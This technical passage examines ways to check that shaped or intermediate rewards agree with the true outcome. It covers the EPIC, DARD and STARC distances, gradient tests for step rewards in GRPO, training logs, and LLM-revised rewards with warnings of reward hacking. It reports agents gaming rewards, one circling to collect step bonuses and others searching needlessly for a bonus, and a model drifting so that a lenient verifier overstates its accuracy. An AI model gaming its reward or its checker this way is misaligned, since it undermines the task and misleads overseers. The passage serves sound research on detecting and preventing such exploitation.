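Gleave and colleagues tested the distance in a maze where a point has to move around a wall. Two learned rewards had distances of 0.036 and 0.069 from the true reward, and agents trained on them earned true returns of about −5.5, close to the −5.2 of an agent trained on the true reward. Two other learned rewards had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents earned −27 and −31.

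They also built a reward, Mirage, to make the measure fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the goal does. Agents trained on Mirage earned −30, yet its distance from the true reward was only 0.017 when random actions supplied the transitions and 0.00005 when an expert did, because neither visits that spot often. A mixture of random and expert behaviour raised the distance to 0.40. Training pushes agents to find places like this, which a coverage distribution drawn from past behaviour can easily miss.

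### DARD and STARC

EPIC can also reject a good reward, because its canonical form uses random jumps between states. For a home robot, these would include teleporting across a room. A learned reward may give any value to a jump that never occurred in its training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore replaced the random next states with ones that a model of the environment predicts. Let $m_T(x)$ be the average reward for a random action in state $x$ when the model predicts the next state. Their distance, DARD, uses

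$$R(s,a,s') - m_T(s) + \gamma\,m_T(s') - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(S',A,S'')\right],$$

where $A$ is a random action, $S'$ a predicted successor of $s$ and $S''$ a predicted successor of $s'$.

In a robot-arm task, agents trained on one learned reward earned a return of 82.3, and agents trained on another earned 32.8. With transitions from random actions, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the worse reward (0.165) than for the better one (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for the worse reward and 0.050 for the better one. Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly where all nearby moves earn almost the same reward, because it then compares mostly noise.

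In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD has no proven regret bound and that its last term can still pair states that never follow each other. They describe a family of distances that also ignores redistribution over next states. A STARC distance is therefore zero exactly when two rewards order all policies alike, in line with the policy-ordering theorem. One way to get the canonical form is to pick any fixed policy π, even a random one, and calculate

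$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\right],$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the return that π can expect from state $s$. This is simply the advantage of each action under π. The method then scales each list of advantages to the same size and measures how far apart the two lists are.

The guarantee is stronger than EPIC's. Suppose training on the total reward moves the agent from policy π to a policy π′ whose total is at least as high. Then

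$$J_T(\pi) - J_T(\pi') \le U\left(\max J_T - \min J_T\right) d,$$

where $d$ is the STARC distance and $U$ is a constant for the environment. This covers any two policies, including those of a run that stops early, whereas the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved covers only the best ones. There is also a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least a fixed multiple of $d$. A large distance therefore means that a harmful change is possible, though training may never make it.

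Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states. The correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.86 for a STARC distance and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance from samples. The estimates ranked five rewards in the expected order, but the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped copy was 0.90, although the true distance was zero.

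### The three distances on a small chain

A chain of three states is enough to show how the measures differ. An agent at the start can stay or move to the middle. From the middle, it can stay or move to the goal, where it receives a terminal reward of 1. From the goal, it returns to the start. The process never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table compares the terminal reward with altered versions of it, and the comparison gives every state and action equal weight. The agent receives the bonus for each step that ends in the middle, including when it stays there.

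| Change to the terminal reward | Best policy | EPIC | DARD | STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward of 1 for an impossible jump from start to goal | Unchanged | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | Unchanged | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Bonus of 0.55 | Stay in the middle forever | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

(All columns use EPIC's formula for the final distance. DARD samples the two actions independently, and STARC uses a random policy.)

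Rewarding a jump that the agent can never make has no effect on training. But when rewards are compared by EPIC distance, a reward that includes such a jump can be further from the terminal reward than one with a bonus that stops the agent from ever reaching the goal. DARD reduces this error, and STARC removes it.

At a bonus of about 0.53, the best policy changes from reaching the goal every third step to never reaching it. None of the distances shows where this happens, because they rise only slightly as the bonus passes that point. EPIC's bound doesn't help either, since at a bonus of 0.5 it allows a loss of more than 100, although the agent can earn at most about 3.3 in terminal reward. A distance is therefore more useful for choosing between candidate rewards than for approving one.

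The experiments in these three papers use grids, random environments and simulated physical tasks, not language-model agents. For a language-model agent, EPIC would need reward values for transitions between unrelated conversations. STARC looks more practical, because a designer could estimate each turn's advantage under the terminal reward and under the total reward by sampling continuations from a frozen copy of the model. This would take a lot of computation, and the estimates would be noisy.

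### Rank correlation on a batch

A simpler check needs only a batch of finished rollouts. The designer ranks them by total intermediate reward and by outcome, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings.

Gleave and colleagues tested a similar method that correlates the returns themselves. It can fail when rollouts start in different states, because shaping then adds a different constant to each return. On a simple movement task, it gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. For a language model, each prompt is a different starting state, so calculating the correlation separately for each prompt is safer.

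The result applies only to the policy that produced the batch. Suppose that early in training the search agent answers immediately in half of its rollouts, with 20% accuracy, and follows policy A in the other half. The number of searches then has a correlation of +0.6 with success, and the bonus passes the check. If the agent later follows A in half of its rollouts and C in the other half, the correlation is −0.5 and the same bonus fails.

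Correlation also ignores size, so a bonus of 0.001 gives the same correlation as a bonus of 1. It is undefined when every rollout in a group has the same outcome, and in that case a bonus can determine GRPO's whole update. A good reward can also fail this check. With γ = 1, correct potential-based shaping gives every rollout for a prompt the same intermediate total, which also leaves the correlation undefined.

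### A gradient test that training contradicted

A gradient test checks update agreement at one policy. It computes the update a reward would produce on a batch and compares its direction with an estimate of the direction that raises success fastest. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, examined whether such tests predict training results. Their main studies, which also covered ways of choosing prompts, used 1,668 runs on six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They fixed each study's hypotheses, main comparisons and margins in a written plan beforehand, but kept the plans internal rather than registering them publicly.

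Their main step reward is a Monte-Carlo reward. They cut each solution to a mathematics problem at five points and sampled continuations from each cut. A segment's credit is the change in the share of continuations that reach the right answer.

Outcome-only GRPO can strengthen or weaken only whole solutions. To isolate what the step reward adds, Singh and colleagues removed the part of its update that reweighting whole solutions could have produced, and compared the rest with the reference direction. In a separate study with its own settings, the mean cosine between the two was 0.84. For two control rewards, one of them a shuffled copy of the Monte-Carlo reward, it was about −0.01.

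The Monte-Carlo reward scores very well on this test, but it did not improve training when Singh and colleagues added it to the outcome reward for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a weight of 1 or less, the model did no better than with the outcome reward alone, and the two were equivalent to within 3 points. With a weight of 5, the model ended 12.4 points lower after the same number of updates. Its accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, while the cosine stayed between 0.969 and 1.000 at the checkpoints during training.

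Updates in the right direction can still make a model worse if they overshoot, and a cosine does not measure how far they go. The high-weight runs seem to have gone too far. Their entropy rose from 0.21 to 0.58, and the policy's divergence from its starting point was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimizing the step reward.

The test also leaves out the component of the step reward's update that reweights whole solutions. The component it examines had 86% to 95% of the update's length, and the omitted component, at right angles to it, had 31% to 51%. The cosine doesn't show whether the omitted component favours the right solutions, and at a weight of 5 that component could compete with the outcome reward.

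The reference direction also comes from sampled continuations, so a high cosine partly shows that two samples of the same quantity agree. It is therefore good evidence that the step scores are accurate, but weaker evidence that training on them will help.

### Equal updates and equal compute

Singh and colleagues also tried a test that accounts for noise. If $u$ is a reward's update and $\hat h$ the estimated best direction, its gradient efficiency is

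$$\frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\langle u,\hat h\rangle\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

For a smooth objective, this quantity is proportional to the largest expected gain from a single step of the best length. With four continuations per cut, the Monte-Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient per update as outcome-only GRPO. In the main studies, which used a lower learning rate, it also scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO after the same number of updates.

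But the continuations accounted for 91% of all the tokens that the model generated. With the same number of tokens, the model made 50 updates with the Monte-Carlo reward and 584 without it, and it ended 14.3 points behind. A repeat with twelve new random seeds gave a similar gap, and fewer continuations narrowed it:

| Continuations per cut | Points behind at equal tokens | Points behind at equal training time |
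|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 11.2 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.2 |

The gaps are smaller at equal training time because the hardware generates text in large batches more cheaply than it trains on it.

Efficiency per token ranked the three versions in the right order, at 0.15, 0.27 and 0.45 times that of outcome-only GRPO. Singh and colleagues then used efficiency per token to forecast accuracy for these versions and for two rewards that need less compute and are based on a learned value function. For each of the five, the forecasts were too high on average, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, about as large as the gains the researchers were trying to detect.

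The size of the gap depends on the set-up. In these runs, solutions were limited to 380 tokens, and 73% of the untrained model's solutions hit that limit before finishing, so every run partly trained the model to finish in time. In another study, the limit was 768 tokens, and each of four step-reward variants got as much training time as outcome-only GRPO. None of the four scored higher than GRPO. The variant with four continuations scored 3.3 points lower, and the variant with one scored 1.1 points lower, a difference that could be chance.

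Choosing prompts that the model was likely to solve about half the time worked better, with gains of 1.7 and 0.8 points on two of the six models using the same number of tokens. But outcome-only GRPO with a retuned learning rate came within half a point of those results.

The evidence is limited to mathematics and small models, and the step rewards were adapted from published methods rather than copied exactly. Even so, it shows that a step reward can agree with the outcome and still be a poor use of computation.

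### What to log during training

Checks made before training cannot anticipate every behaviour that the agent will learn. During training, the total reward can rise while success falls, so the designer should log its parts separately, along with a few other measurements:

| Measurement | Possible sign of conflict | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal and intermediate reward, separately | Intermediate rises while terminal falls | Random variation between batches |
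| Steps per episode | More steps without more success | Harder tasks in recent batches |
| Unfinished episodes | A growing share | A turn limit that is too low |
| Entropy | A sharp rise or fall | An agent settling on a good policy |
| Success on held-out tasks | Lags further behind training success | Held-out tasks of a different kind |
| Groups with uniform outcomes | A growing share while bonuses still vary | An agent that is getting better |

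No single measurement is enough. In the failed runs with a weight of 5, response length stayed within 1% of that in the low-weight runs, so only the other measurements would have revealed the problem. Entropy did not reveal the template collapse in *RAGEN-2*.

Held-out success is most useful when measured with a stricter checker than the one used for training. Singh and colleagues used a default verifier that looked for the answer in a box, as the task required, but accepted the last number in the solution if there was no box. In some runs, the model gradually stopped using the box. In one study, accuracy under the default verifier exceeded accuracy under a strict one by more than 10 points in up to 49 of 408 evaluations. When Singh and colleagues retrained those configurations with the strict verifier, the drift did not appear in any of 2,196 evaluations, and accuracy did not suffer.

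### Using the logs to repair a reward

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, turned this kind of monitoring into an automatic procedure. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes a reward function for a small agent that trains with PPO. The agent trains for 500 episodes, and a program then applies simple rules to the results:

- If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns of possible reward hacking.
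- If the average reward is below 0.1 and the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak.

Another rule, for stalled progress, needs more than 1,000 episodes, so it never applied in these short runs. The language model receives the warnings and revises the function, up to three times. A new agent then trains on the final version for 3,000 episodes.

In one case, the language model added a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it and completed the task only about 5% of the time, which is the pattern described by the first rule.

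The table shows success rates on three grid tasks, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | No added reward | First version | After revision | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key, open a door, reach a goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Find a key along a corridor of rooms | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Cross a gap in lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

These figures overstate what the warnings contributed, because the revision prompts also listed common mistakes in reward design. When Wang and colleagues kept that list but removed the warnings, the agents still succeeded 87.6% of the time on the first task and 70.7% on the second. When the prompts gave only the raw numbers, without the list or the warnings, the rates were 68.6% and 11.5%.

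In a fairer comparison, Wang and colleagues gave three language models the same list and a full description of the environment from the start, then tested them on the first two tasks. Revision changed the success rate by between −5.6 and +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The warnings were also sometimes wrong. A high reward with little success can mean the agent is exploiting the reward, but a useful subgoal reward produces the same pattern while the agent is still learning the early steps. In a small test with three runs per version, removing the reward-hacking rule raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%.

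The clearest false alarms came from simulated running and hopping robots. These tasks have no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking in every round. In response, the language model removed parts of the reward that were working. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning rule with one based on whether returns were rising or falling, which stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve performance.

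### An audit of the search bonus

As before, assume that the chance of a correct answer peaks at 0.8 after two searches and falls evenly to 0.3 after nine. Suppose the designer of the search agent proposes a bonus of $b = 0.1$ per search. This proposal is bad because policy C now earns 1.2 on average and policy A only 1.0. The bonus still looks modest, since a good rollout with two searches collects only 0.2 from it. Which checks would reveal the problem?

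| Check | Result | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| A third search before answering | Gains 0.1, loses 0.071 | No |
| Success after two searches against ten searches and no answer | 1.2 against 1.0 | Yes |
| Success after two searches against success after nine | 1.2 against 1.9 | No |
| Correlation early in training | +0.6 | Yes |
| Correlation once the agent mixes A and C | −0.5 | No |
| Warning for high reward and low success, under policy C | Reward 1.2, success 30% | Yes |

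The delay check reveals the problem before any training, while the hand-made rollouts reveal it only if the designer includes a padded success. Among these three policies, every success scores higher than every failure, so rollout agreement holds even though the best policy has changed. A gradient test would give the same results as the correlations, since both rewards favour searching at first but rank A and C differently once the choice is between them.

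During training, the success rate would rise toward 80% and then fall to 30%, while the total reward kept rising. The reward-hacking rule would not trigger a warning, because 30% is above its 20% limit. The separate logs would show success falling as the number of searches grew.

The designer could give the bonus only for the first two searches, which puts A ahead of B and C again. The STARC distance from the terminal reward, calculated with an agent that searches or answers at random, falls from 0.38 to 0.08.

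The earlier limit of 0.025 per search still applies on easy questions, where the agent is right 85% of the time without searching and 80% after two searches. Cutting the bonus to 0.02 seems to solve the problem.

GRPO's normalization undoes that fix. In a group with eight searching rollouts and eight that don't search, there is about a 5% chance that all 16 succeed. When they do, their rewards differ only by the bonus, so the searching rollouts get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Averaged over all groups, the update still favours searching. The designer could avoid this by adopting VeriGate's rule and giving the bonus only in groups where every rollout fails. Such groups almost never occur on easy questions, so whether the agent learns to search there depends on the terminal reward. On questions that the agent cannot yet answer, it still learns to search from the bonus.
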